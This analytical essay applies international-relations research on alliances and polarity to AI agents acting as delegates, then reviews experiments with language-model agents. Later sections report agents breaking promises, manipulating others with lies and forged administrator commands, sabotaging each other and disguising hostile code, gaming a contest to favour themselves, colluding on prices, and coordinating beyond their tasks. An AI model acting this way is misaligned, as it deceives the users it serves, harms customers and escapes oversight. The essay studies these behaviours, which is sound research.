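Researchers still make choices that can change their results. To measure polarity, they must decide which states are great powers, and whether to count strong states or separate camps. To check whether an ally kept its word, they must decide which wars the treaty covered and how much help was enough. In one dataset that Storm examines, a state takes part in a war only if it loses at least 100 soldiers or sends at least 1,000. An ally that sent weapons, money and 900 soldiers would not count as having joined if all the soldiers survived.

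### Fewer wars or smaller ones?

Michael Haas was one of the first to test the theories of polarity. In *International Subsystems*, he compared groups of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, using lists of wars that Richardson and Quincy Wright had compiled. He concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars. His classifications of polarity played no significant role under one statistical method, so he relied on another that sorts variables into clusters. Wayman also suspects that Haas classified systems by impression, without separating the distribution of strength from the pattern of alliances.

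Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's *Measuring Systemic Polarity* (1975) studied alliances among all states in the twentieth century. He grouped states with similar alliances into clusters and counted the pairs of clusters that might come into conflict. According to Wayman, the number of pairs had a correlation of 0.32 with the amount of war in the next five years, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The increase in pairs over the previous five years had a correlation of 0.52. More clusters therefore went with more war, as Waltz would have expected.

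Wayman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about alliances. He studied only the major powers, which numbered between four and eight at any time from 1815 to 1965. He compared their strength and alliances, at intervals of about five years, with the wars of the following five years. He measured war in nation-months, so a war in which six countries fight for ten months counts as 60.

He called strength concentrated if the top two powers held more than half of all the major powers' capabilities:

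| | Top two hold more than half | Top two hold half or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the period | 66% | 34% |
| Share of major-power wars that began then | 73% | 27% |
| Share of those wars that were large | About 25% | About 75% |

Wars were about as frequent whether strength was concentrated or spread out, but they were much more likely to be large when it was spread out. This fits the argument that a dominant power can abandon a reckless ally. It also contradicts the common idea that systems with many powers have frequent small wars while systems with two have rare large ones.

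The table is weaker evidence for Waltz than it looks, because the threshold of one half is low. If five powers held 30%, 22%, 16%, 16% and 16% of all capabilities, Wayman would call the system bipolar, even though the second power is only slightly stronger than the other three. The large wars also include both world wars, which had many causes besides the distribution of strength.

To measure alliances, Wayman counted a group of major powers as one bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others. He divided the total number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. This ratio had almost no correlation with the concentration of strength (0.01), which supports his decision to treat the two measures separately.

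In the twentieth century, war increased as the major powers gathered into fewer camps. The correlation between changes in the ratio and changes in war was −0.56, though with only about 13 such changes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to −0.85. Wayman takes the result to support his view that two camps make war more likely, but nation-months don't separate the number of wars from their size.

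In the nineteenth century, alliances tended to loosen before larger wars. Wayman suggests that hostility caused both the loosening and the wars, and that states fearing a war left their blocs so they could choose among more partners. He had no data on hostility to test this. Wars also changed alliances, since blocs tended to break up after them in both centuries.

Wayman and Bueno de Mesquita disagree partly because they measure different things. Bueno de Mesquita's method treated Finland and Mongolia as a separate cluster in 1960. Adding it to the other ten raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. Wayman's measure ranks the alliances of the 1950s as the most bipolar of any decade since the Napoleonic Wars, while Bueno de Mesquita's ranks the decade among the four most multipolar. When Wayman compared eight published measures of alliance polarity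 with his own, some had significant correlations in opposite directions.

We also cannot tell from statistics whether nuclear weapons or the presence of two superpowers kept the peace during the Cold War, and more data would not help. The Cold War was the only long period since 1815 in which two states were far stronger than all the rest, and it began within a few years of the first nuclear weapons. Trade, which Jackson and Nei emphasise, is a third possible explanation because it grew in the same decades.

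### Counting wars among three powers

Motin avoids the nuclear problem by going back to ancient history. His three systems of three great powers lasted 174 years in total and had nine central wars, or one every 19 years. He compares this with one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 years in systems of more than three powers. With a larger dataset, the figures are one every 31 years for bipolar systems and one every 85 for systems of more than three powers. Three-power systems had the most frequent wars in both comparisons, but neither comparison supports Waltz's claim that two powers are more peaceful than many.

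Nine wars are too few to establish the difference. If such wars began at random, nine in 174 years would fit a long-run average anywhere from one every 10 years to one every 42. The count also depends on judgement. Motin acknowledges that the almost constant fighting among China's Three Kingdoms could count as one long conflict instead of three central wars. The average for three powers would then be one every 25 years.

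He was surprised to find that the second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars and the weakest started none. His explanation is that the second power can gain supremacy by defeating the first, and knows that the third is unlikely to help the first eliminate it. If three companies each controlled a bloc of delegates, this would be a reason to watch the second-largest bloc closely, though seven wars in three ancient systems are a weak basis for a forecast.

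### How often allies keep their promises

Leeds, Long and Mitchell found in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that allies did what their treaties required 74.5% of the time. Earlier studies had suggested that alliances were of little use in war, but they measured only whether allies fought, not whether the treaty required them to. Siverson and King found that allies joined their partners' wars only 23% of the time, and Sabrosky put the figure at 27%.

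Italy's neutrality in 1914 shows why the two questions have different answers. Italy did not fight, but it did not break its treaty, which did not require it to join a war its allies had started. Many other treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, or promised only neutrality, which an ally honours by staying out of the war.

The next table compares the main estimates. Storm reports all of them except the last, which comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

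| Study | Period | Question | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Did the ally fight? | 23% |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Did the ally fight? | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Did the ally do what it promised? | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Did the ally do what it promised? | 50%, or 41% for defence pacts |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Did the allies do what they promised? | About 67% |

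Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's lower figures come mainly from the years since 1945. Going by the totals and percentages in Storm's review, allies honoured defence pacts in 36 of 59 cases before 1945 (61%) but in only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%). Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after the Second World War, especially for alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of the fall among those alliances.

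The 14% figure probably reflects which alliances were tested by war more than how reliable alliances are in general. Of the defence alliances active before 1945, 53% faced a war that tested them, compared with 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Attackers have good reason to avoid firm alliances and challenge weak ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would keep their word 95% of the time, while the other 20 are weak and would do so 30% of the time. If attackers challenge 5% of the firm alliances and half of the weak ones, there will be 14 tests, and allies will keep their word in about half of them. If all 100 alliances were tested, allies would keep their word 82% of the time.

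The American record shows how much the results depend on definitions. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States kept none of the defence pledges that war tested after 1945. Storm finds only five such cases, and several are odd. When El Salvador and Honduras fought each other in 1969, the United States had a defence commitment to both, so helping either would have meant fighting the other. In the Taiwan crisis of 1958, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys part of the way to the islands under attack, but the data do not count this as joining the war. The data also leave out the only time NATO has invoked its defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

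Other research looks at why allies break their word. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) puts the rate of violation at about 25% and tries to explain the violations rather than treating them as random. Hwang cites evidence that stronger members are more likely to break their promises. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies are no more reliable than other governments in similar surroundings, and that allies in dangerous surroundings are the most likely to abandon a commitment. If so, an average rate will overstate how much help a state can expect when it is in the most danger.

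### Whether a defence pact prevents an attack

An ally that often stays out of the war might still deter an attack, because most states without a pact never join. The argument for deterrence assumes that defence pacts make their members more likely to fight on the victim's side. Johnson noted in *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention* that theories of alliances relied on this assumption without evidence for it.

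In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds separated alliances by what their members promised. States whose allies had promised to defend them were less likely to face a militarised dispute. But a potential attacker was more likely to start one if its allies had promised to join an attack, or if outside powers had promised to stay neutral. On this evidence, C could embolden A just by promising to stay neutral.

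Several later studies also found that defence pacts deter attacks, according to Hwang's review. Other scholars, including Vasquez, see alliances as one of the steps towards war between rivals, because each new pact alarms the other side. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers used this argument to challenge the evidence for deterrence. Leeds and Johnson replied that a credible alliance makes an attack more dangerous for the attacker and less likely to succeed.

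The dispute is hard to settle because states sign defence pacts when they feel threatened. In a hypothetical world of 1,000 states, 100 are threatened and each has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, while the other 900 are safe and each has a 0.1% chance. Half of the threatened states sign pacts, which cut their risk to 5%, and none of the safe states do. The states with pacts will then be attacked about eight times as often as the states without them, even though each pact halved its signer's risk. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing states with similar rivals, neighbours and strength, but they can't observe everything that made a government feel threatened.

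In a master's thesis, *Overlapping Alliances and the Risk of Interstate Conflict*, Huang (2025) studied 199 states between 1960 and 2000. Huang measured how many independent routes of defence pacts connected each pair of states, giving more weight to treaties with costly joint institutions. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a 23% higher yearly risk of a militarised dispute, provided that at least one of the backup treaties had such institutions.

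Long-standing rivalries accounted for 88% of that association, which would leave about 3 of the 23 percentage points. Huang thinks rivals' strong backup alliances can look like preparation for a fight. The rivals may equally have built them because they already expected a fight, and it is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right.

Counting treaties can also exaggerate a state's protection. Huang's example is Britain, which had many allies when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. But NATO's defence clause did not apply south of the Tropic of Cancer, and the United States wanted good relations with Argentina.

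A reliable alliance may also face more dangerous opponents when deterrence fails. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* found that unreliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. This may be because only a very determined challenger confronts a state whose allies will almost certainly fight, or because a state with doubtful allies gives way sooner. Someone who looked only at disputes that had already begun could wrongly conclude that reliable allies are dangerous.

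### Restraint and the American exception

In Fang, Johnson and Leeds's model in *To Concede or to Resist?*, an alliance can restrain the target of a demand as well as the challenger. Researchers who look only for attacks an alliance deterred will therefore miss crises in which it led the target to make a deal.

Hwang tested whether major powers restrain their weaker allies, using data on 792 cases in which a government faced a crisis between 1918 and 2016. Weaker states in a defence pact with a major power were less likely to respond with military force, mainly during the Cold War. This is consistent with restraint by the major power, although its protection may also have made force unnecessary. The finding is harder to generalise because both superpowers had an unusually strong reason during the Cold War to keep their allies' quarrels from turning nuclear.

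Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examines how often alliances have pulled the United States into conflicts since 1945 and identifies only five possible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley considers the role of alliances unclear even in these cases. In War on the Rocks, he argues that allies can give American leaders a second opinion about a proposed intervention and political cover when they decide to stay out.

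The 1954 Taiwan Strait crisis appears in Beckley's list as a possible case of entanglement and in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data as a pledge that the United States did not keep. Both descriptions are defensible, since the United States risked a war because of Taiwan but did not fight one.

Beckley attributes the rarity of entanglement largely to America's position as a superpower with many allies. The United States could use loopholes in its treaties, play allies off against one another and ignore demands that endangered it. An ordinary delegate would have far less bargaining power, so the American record is a poor guide to how often such a delegate would be drawn into an ally's war. The record is more relevant to a very large bloc that small groups of delegates depend on for protection.

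### Using these numbers for delegates

The rates at which states honour alliances could help to estimate q, the chance that an ally joins a war in the simple model of how wars spread. They are not estimates of q themselves, because they cover only wars in which a treaty obligation applied. If a is the chance that a pledge applies to a given war and h the chance that the ally honours it, then for a delegate with k allies not yet in the war,

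R = kah

If a delegate has 150 such allies and they honour their pledges two thirds of the time, R stays below 1 only if a pledge applies in fewer than 1% of wars. If they honour them only 14% of the time, the limit is still only 5%. The large disagreement about how reliable states are therefore hardly matters for a dense network of delegates, because even quite unreliable allies could spread a giant war unless their pledges applied very rarely.

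That makes the wording of pledges more important than the loyalty of those who make them. Leeds and colleagues got a very different picture of alliances between states by reading what the treaties said. Delegates could likewise limit a pledge to named attackers or particular kinds of break-in.

The value of h depends heavily on what states are like. Governments have days or weeks to reconsider, and voters or generals may object to losing soldiers in someone else's war. A pledge that code carries out automatically might be kept nearly every time, but an AI delegate that decides afresh each time and can easily find new partners might desert more often than any government.

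The findings on polarity are even harder to apply to AI delegates. Even if delegates formed a few lasting blocs, the Cold War would be a good comparison only if those blocs also had something like secure nuclear retaliation.

Delegates would be easier to study than states in one respect, because they could fight far more often. States have fought only about a hundred wars with one another since 1816, by the usual definition. Delegates would pass that number in two weeks at the eight first strikes a day assumed earlier. If researchers could see how many allies each of 400 participants brought in, and these decisions were independent, they could estimate R to within about 0.1. At an R of 0.9, eight strikes a day would produce 400 participants in five days. If R were 1.1, however, a giant war would probably start before the researchers had finished counting, so they would have to measure R in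 a simulation or a small, isolated network first.

They could also assign alliances at random, which is impossible with states. If half of the delegates in a trial received defence pacts by lottery, delegates that already expected an attack would be no more likely than others to have one. A difference in how often the two groups were attacked would then show whether the pacts deterred or provoked attacks, at least for delegates and attackers like those in the trial.

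## What experiments with human players and language models show

Researchers can run the same game hundreds of times and change a single rule, which they can't do with historical events. In *Balance of Power and System Stability*, Van Belle (1998) had people play a seven-player game of power politics over the internet, which let him collect a very large number of runs quickly. He wanted to test whether the theorems of Wagner and of Niou and Ordeshook apply to people in a much messier world than the theorems assume. Like them, he called an order stable if every player survives. He compared the distribution of power with the number of players left at the end.

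Van Belle designed the game to isolate the effects of the system as a whole, but he found in *Regime change and system stability* (2000) that regime changes inside the players' countries put players in more danger and made the order less likely to stay stable. The nearest equivalent for AI delegates may be a software update that changes how they behave, which could reach millions of them on the same day.

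### Diplomacy and war games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European great power shortly before the First World War. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so a player usually needs another's support to take a defended territory. Players negotiate and then write their orders in secret, and the rules let them break promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning algorithm, played at a human level. Later analysis attributed its success mainly to good strategy rather than good communication.

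Cicero needed special training on human games, but Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy. They had four models play France in eight games each, tracked the promises each model made, and used another model to judge whether France's next orders kept them.

| What France promised | Share of promises broken, lowest to highest model |
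| --- | --- |
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack the other player | 19–49% |
| To attack a third player together | 60–78% |
| To support the other player's units | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most. The models may also have broken promises by accident. A player that forgets a promise to help will break it, while one that forgets a promise not to attack will probably keep it anyway. The judge counted any failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Invalid orders alone are unlikely to explain why two thirds or more of the promises of support failed, but these figures don't show how many of the failures were deliberate.

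The models kept between 24% and 34% of their promises of support, which are the closest thing in the game to a defence pledge. Allies this unreliable would be little help to a player under attack, though in a dense network they could still spread a war very widely.

Some behavior in these games looks like balancing. With nearly every model, a player's relations with the others got much worse as it gained territory. Friendships also seemed to hold strong players back. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even when it was winning. It did clearly better than Kimi-K2, another strong model, when negotiation wasn't allowed, but only about as well when it was. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies in the games with negotiation.

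They also staged a crisis in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over. Lying improved relations in 11% of attempts. A fake command from an administrator worked in 31%, and when it worked, it changed the other player's attitude more than a successful lie did. No foreign minister in 1914 could have turned an enemy into a friend by forging a line of text. The targets were all copies of one small model with no instructions about such tricks, so better models may resist them.

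War games with language models began at about the same time as the Diplomacy experiments. In the early games, models often tended strongly to escalate, with large differences between them. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence. Conflict came sooner when the two sides found each other credible. If delegates behaved the same way, a firm pledge that both A and B believed might hasten the war it was meant to deter.

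### Adding a third agent

To find out whether numbers matter, a researcher has to change the number of players and leave everything else alone. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, did this with a much simpler game. Two copies of a language model each choose to attack or do nothing. If either attacks, the game ends. Otherwise they choose again, for up to ten periods, but they don't know how many periods there will be. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent, from best to worst, without giving them numerical values:

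1. It attacks and the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing and the other attacks.

Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. In one version there are three agents, and an agent does worst if it does nothing while at least one of the others attacks. In another, two agents can send each other public messages. In the last, two agents know that the game lasts exactly ten periods. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

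The next table shows how often the games ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the totals that Chupilkin reports with one model left out. The third column shows how often the games would have ended in war if a third agent changed nobody's behaviour, a calculation explained below.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents, if behaviour stays the same | Three agents | Two agents with messages | Two agents, known end |
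| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 71% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

Every model fought more often when there were three agents, as Waltz would have expected. But war becomes more likely with a third agent even if nobody is any more aggressive, because there is one more agent that might attack. If agents attack independently and the war rate among two of them is W₂, the rate among three should be

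W₃ = 1 − (1 − W₂)^(3/2)

For the overall rate of 65%, this gives 79%, which is close to the actual 81.3%, so the extra attacker seems to explain nearly all of the rise.

This is misleading, because 65% is an average of three models that usually fought and one that never did. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging gives only 71%, so the extra attacker explains about 6 percentage points of the 16-point rise.

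The number of attackers in each war supports the same conclusion. In the two-agent games, the formula's assumption of independence works very well, implying that both agents should have attacked in about 26 games, when they did so in 27. With three agents, the same attack rates imply about 18 games in which all three attack, but there were 33. Of the 65 wars among three agents, 51 had more than one attacker. In two-agent games, 49% of the agents attacked, compared with 62% in three-agent games, so each agent seems to have become more willing to attack when it faced two others.

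This makes sense if the agents attacked because they thought they might be attacked. An agent that thinks each other agent has an independent 40% chance of attacking would put its own risk of being attacked at 40% with one other agent and 64% with two. GPT-5's private notes included this kind of reasoning: "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst."

Sonnet fought no wars in 20 games with two agents, but six with three. An extra attacker can't explain this if Sonnet never attacks when there are two agents. Even if it sometimes does, the attack rate most favourable to this explanation gives only about a 1% chance of no wars with two agents and at least six with three. Sonnet also accounts for most of the rise that the extra attacker leaves unexplained. The other models already fought so often with two agents that their rates could not rise much.

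### What Chupilkin's game leaves out

The best outcome for an agent in this game is to attack a peaceful opponent, so an agent has as much reason to attack out of greed as out of fear. In the opening example, by contrast, A attacked B only because it expected B to attack. A fairer test of the security dilemma would make mutual peace the best outcome for everyone.

Agents also can't choose whom to attack, help a victim, or make binding promises. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the number of agents, not chain-ganging, which requires allies. It is also a weak test of Deutsch and Singer's argument, because agents with only one issue between them can't form cross-cutting ties.

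The change from two agents to three may also be a poor guide to what happens with larger numbers. Motin considers three the worst number of great powers, while Mearsheimer's argument about pairs implies that four or five should be worse still. Both would have predicted Chupilkin's result. A version with five or ten agents could distinguish between the two views, but for most of these models it would need payoffs that encourage war less, because their war rate is already 100% and can't rise.

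Chupilkin also classified the agents' private notes. Precautionary or preemptive arguments made up 34% of the notes in three-agent games and 28% in two-agent games. But agents write a note in every period, so a peaceful two-agent game produces 20 notes, while a game that goes straight to war produces only two. About 84% of the notes from the basic game came from games that stayed peaceful. Fewer games stayed peaceful with three agents, so the proportions could have changed even if no agent had reasoned differently.

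Knowing when the game would end damaged cooperation more than adding a third agent did. When the agents knew there were ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Every version had the same ten-period limit, so only the agents' knowledge had changed. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so each agent should attack. Both can foresee this, which removes the reason for restraint in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. Several models produced this argument explicitly. This is a bad sign for flash coalitions like Krier's, because everyone can foresee the end of a coalition that exists for a single purchase.

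### Messages that came too late

Allowing messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes the drop to agents using the messages to build trust and agree on rules. In one game, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round in advance. Sonnet wrote warmly about partnership, and Gemini about shared long-term gains.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and nearly all the wars began in the first:

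| | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 80 | 80 |
| Wars that began in the first period | 51 | 33 |
| Games still peaceful after the first period | 29 | 47 |
| Of those, games that later ended in war | 1 | 1 |

The whole reduction therefore took place before either agent had read a message from the other. Games that were peaceful through the first period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages. The messages may have helped keep some of these games peaceful, but there is no evidence of this in the results.

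Having the channel must somehow have made the difference. An agent that expects to talk later may see more value in keeping the game going. A model that has to write a public statement alongside its choice may prefer a choice it can defend, although some agents cheerfully announced that they were attacking. Either way, a direct line between A and B might reduce the danger of a first strike even if neither had time to use it.

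An agent in this game could also promise peace and attack in the same period, so its messages didn't prove what it would do. Chupilkin's experiment therefore doesn't test verifiable pledges or shared logs.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents did not expect a conflict, unlike those in Chupilkin's game, who knew from the start that they might have to fight. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested and watched the agents for four hours each time.

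All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, and some disguised hostile code as the work of another agent. None had set out to fight, but their instructions were incompatible. This is the kind of conflict between loyal agents that Hammond and colleagues warned about. Disguising who wrote hostile code would also make it harder to enforce a boycott or apply a defensive pledge.

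Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, where an agent locks the others out; passivity, where all but one agent give up; truce, which requires every agent to agree; and unresolved, where the conflict was still going on when time ran out. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or were unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

That is a large improvement, but it measures how conflicts ended, not how many agents avoided fighting. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by forcibly locking out the others, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Such a reversal is possible only if the losing agents still exist and their losses can be undone. Anthropic also found that Mythos-class models were often quicker to use force successfully, so greater skill did not by itself make them more peaceful.

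Many of the agents that made peace apologised, cleaned up the damage, explained their instructions and asked a human to step in. Delegates under anarchy could ask their own principals to step in, but they would have no common superior to decide between them.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled their conflict themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it was likely to win, and noted that it should not appear to be picking a test to suit itself. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. The settlement was peaceful, but a user who had paid for a loyal agent might not be pleased with it. If the agents had been as loyal as Zuckerberg wants agents to be, the conflict would have continued.

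### Did two agents ever gang up on the third?

Anthropic does not mention any case in hundreds of episodes where two agents allied against the third. Under Motin's theory, we would expect such alliances among three roughly equal powers, since any two can gain by combining.

However, the experiment gave the agents little reason to form alliances. Two states that defeat a third can divide its territory, but a program can't easily end up in two languages at once, so two allies would have had to fight each other after defeating the third agent. An agent that could lock out both rivals by itself also didn't need an ally. A better test would give three agents something they can share, such as computing power, and prevent any one of them from defeating the other two alone.

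In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents did combine, but all of them joined in. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down to the wholesale price. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

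This was a kind of peace at the customers' expense. These agents found it more profitable not to compete, whereas Zuckerberg is relying on competition between agents. They had no outside rival, so there was no balance of power to upset. If a few large blocs sold computing power to everyone else, they might similarly keep the peace by agreeing on prices.

### When agents make the same choice

Anthropic attributes some of its agents' failures to their similarity. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which badly reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a system of limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Delegates that rent space in the same data centre could do something similar in a crisis, when they all need more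 computing power at once.

Chupilkin's two-agent games seem to suggest the opposite. Both players were copies of the same model with almost identical prompts, yet their attacks coincided about as often as if they had decided independently. Both results can be true. The war rate in Chupilkin's games varied greatly by model, from 95% for GPT-5 to zero for Sonnet, but once we know the model, knowing one copy's choice in a particular game helps little in predicting the other's. Anthropic's agents had longer to converge, and in the prisoner's dilemma they could also talk.

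Similar agents can also make poor use of what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual members had showed which was right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

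Allies who have to decide whether A or B struck first may well be in this position. Most of them will have heard A's complaint, and perhaps only one will have seen a log that contradicts it. They would also have to notice when someone lies. Anthropic tested this by having one of four sources lie more and more often, without warning the agents that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models are getting better at this, but models differ enough that two allies could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether their pledges apply.

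### What happens when one agent is much stronger

In the games described so far, the rules gave all agents equal powers. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the others. Four agents take money from a shared pool, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 per round from a pool that starts at $120. In another version, one agent is a "king", who moves last and can take everything that remains.

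For the six models with detailed results, the pool survived all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs when the agents were equal, but in only 7 of 30 when there was a "king", who moved last and could take more than the others. In GPT-5's runs, the pool always survived among equals and never with a king. With a weaker "boss", who moved last but could take no more than the others, the pool survived in 14 runs, so moving last reduced survival even without the right to take more. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make outcomes worse for a group when resources are limited.

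The game doesn't test balancing, because it doesn't involve war and the three weaker agents had no way to resist. But the results suggest that a powerful agent can't be relied on to restrain itself, which gives the others a reason to want allies.

### Coercion inside an alliance

An alliance can also face a threat from its own strongest member. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) studies this with a game about American efforts to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. Denmark and the United States are both in NATO, so the ally that would normally lead the defence of a threatened member is the one making the threat.

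Adl and Williams describe resistance as a problem of numbers. Suppose that a member gets 1 if it stays out of the dispute. If it resists, it gets 4 for upholding the alliance's rules but has to pay an equal share of a total cost of 12. With m members resisting, each of them gets

4 − 12/m

which is more than 1 only if m is at least 5. If members expect few others to resist, nobody does, and if they expect enough others to, everyone does. Unlike the players in a volunteer's dilemma, these members are willing to act, but only in company. Denmark's large increase in Arctic defence spending might help by showing the others that at least one member will resist.

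In the simulation, AI models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Over five rounds, each player picks from eight actions. Adl and Williams count four of these as escalation: military threats, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave the alliance. They used eight models and described the situation in several ways.

The prompt's description of the dispute had a large effect on how often the models escalated. Escalation made up 10.7% of actions in the basic version and 28.6% when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more in the second case, though the increase was very small for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for Kimi K2.6. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the figure was 10.9%. If delegates react in the same way, a principal's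 description of a dispute may affect whether its delegate escalates.

The data are seriously flawed because a stand-in program, not the AI models, produced some of the games. Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English-language games behind their main results as mock runs and another 70 as uncertain, or 15% in total. If these doubtful games were equally common in each version, the main effect would remain. Even if every action in them was an escalation in the takeover version and none was in the basic version, escalation in the genuine games would still have risen from about 13% to 16%. The true increase is probably much larger.

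One of the paper's more striking results is unreliable. The paper reports 58 games in which the United States gained concessions peacefully, mostly by making offers to Denmark and never addressing Greenland directly. But 49 of these games were in Danish or Chinese, and the paper classifies no game in either language as genuine. In English, the United States gained concessions peacefully in only 9 of 2,037 games.

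Their finding about Russia is more solid, though hard to interpret. They expected more escalation when Russia's instructions made it a spoiler that benefits from divisions in NATO, but escalation fell from 22.2% to 16.1%. Perhaps an obvious common enemy made the allies more careful with one another. But the figures combine the actions of all six players, so they don't show whether the United States threatened less, its allies resisted less or Russia itself behaved differently.

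The same problem affects the main result. More escalation could mean that the strongest ally bullied the others more or that the others stood up to it, and these have opposite implications for a weak delegate in a large bloc. The game also can't test the threshold for resistance, such as whether 5 or 25 members would act together, because a single agent plays NATO.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary both what AI agents promise their allies and how many agents there are. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) calls research on how such agents form groups "conspicuously absent" and mentions an earlier study whose groups of two or three were too small to study this. Chupilkin lists alliance commitments among the features that future games should add.

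Such an experiment could start from Chupilkin's game, with a few changes. Mutual peace would be the best outcome, agents could choose whom to attack, and each would begin with a few allies. The researcher would then vary three things:

- **The pledge.** Allies promise nothing, promise to help only the victim of an attack, or promise to help however the war began.
- **The number of agents.** Groups might have 3, 10, 30 or 100 members.
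- **The strength of defence.** An agent that loses either disappears or recovers from a backup in the next round.

In half of the games, a simple program would play A and always attack B in the first round. These games would all begin with the same first strike, and the researcher could count how many allies joined each side. If defensive pledges work as intended, B's allies should join and A's should stay out. Christensen and Snyder's theory predicts that allies will rush in when defeat is permanent and leave the fighting to others when it isn't. In the other half, A would be free to decide whether to attack, which would show whether a pledge makes a first strike more or less likely.

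These conditions have 24 combinations, so 100 games of each would make 2,400 games, half with a scripted attack. Running them need not be expensive. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of a full game of Diplomacy with a small model at about a dollar, though games with 100 agents or the strongest models would cost considerably more.

Small groups would be of limited use for measuring R. In a group of three, if A attacks B, only one other agent can join, so the chain of agents entering the war would be short even if everyone always kept their pledges. In a group of 100, the chain could grow for several rounds before no agents were left to join. The researcher would also need to give the agents different principals with conflicting interests, and to compare groups that run one model with groups that run several. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a group stayed at peace because of its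 pledges or because it was made up of 100 copies of Sonnet.

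## What AI agents in actual use have done together

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents would meet. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 of them found one another. Over about five days, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board and organised joint projects that no human had asked for. Some gave up their chance of finishing their own task to help the group.

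### Giving up a task for the group

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report.

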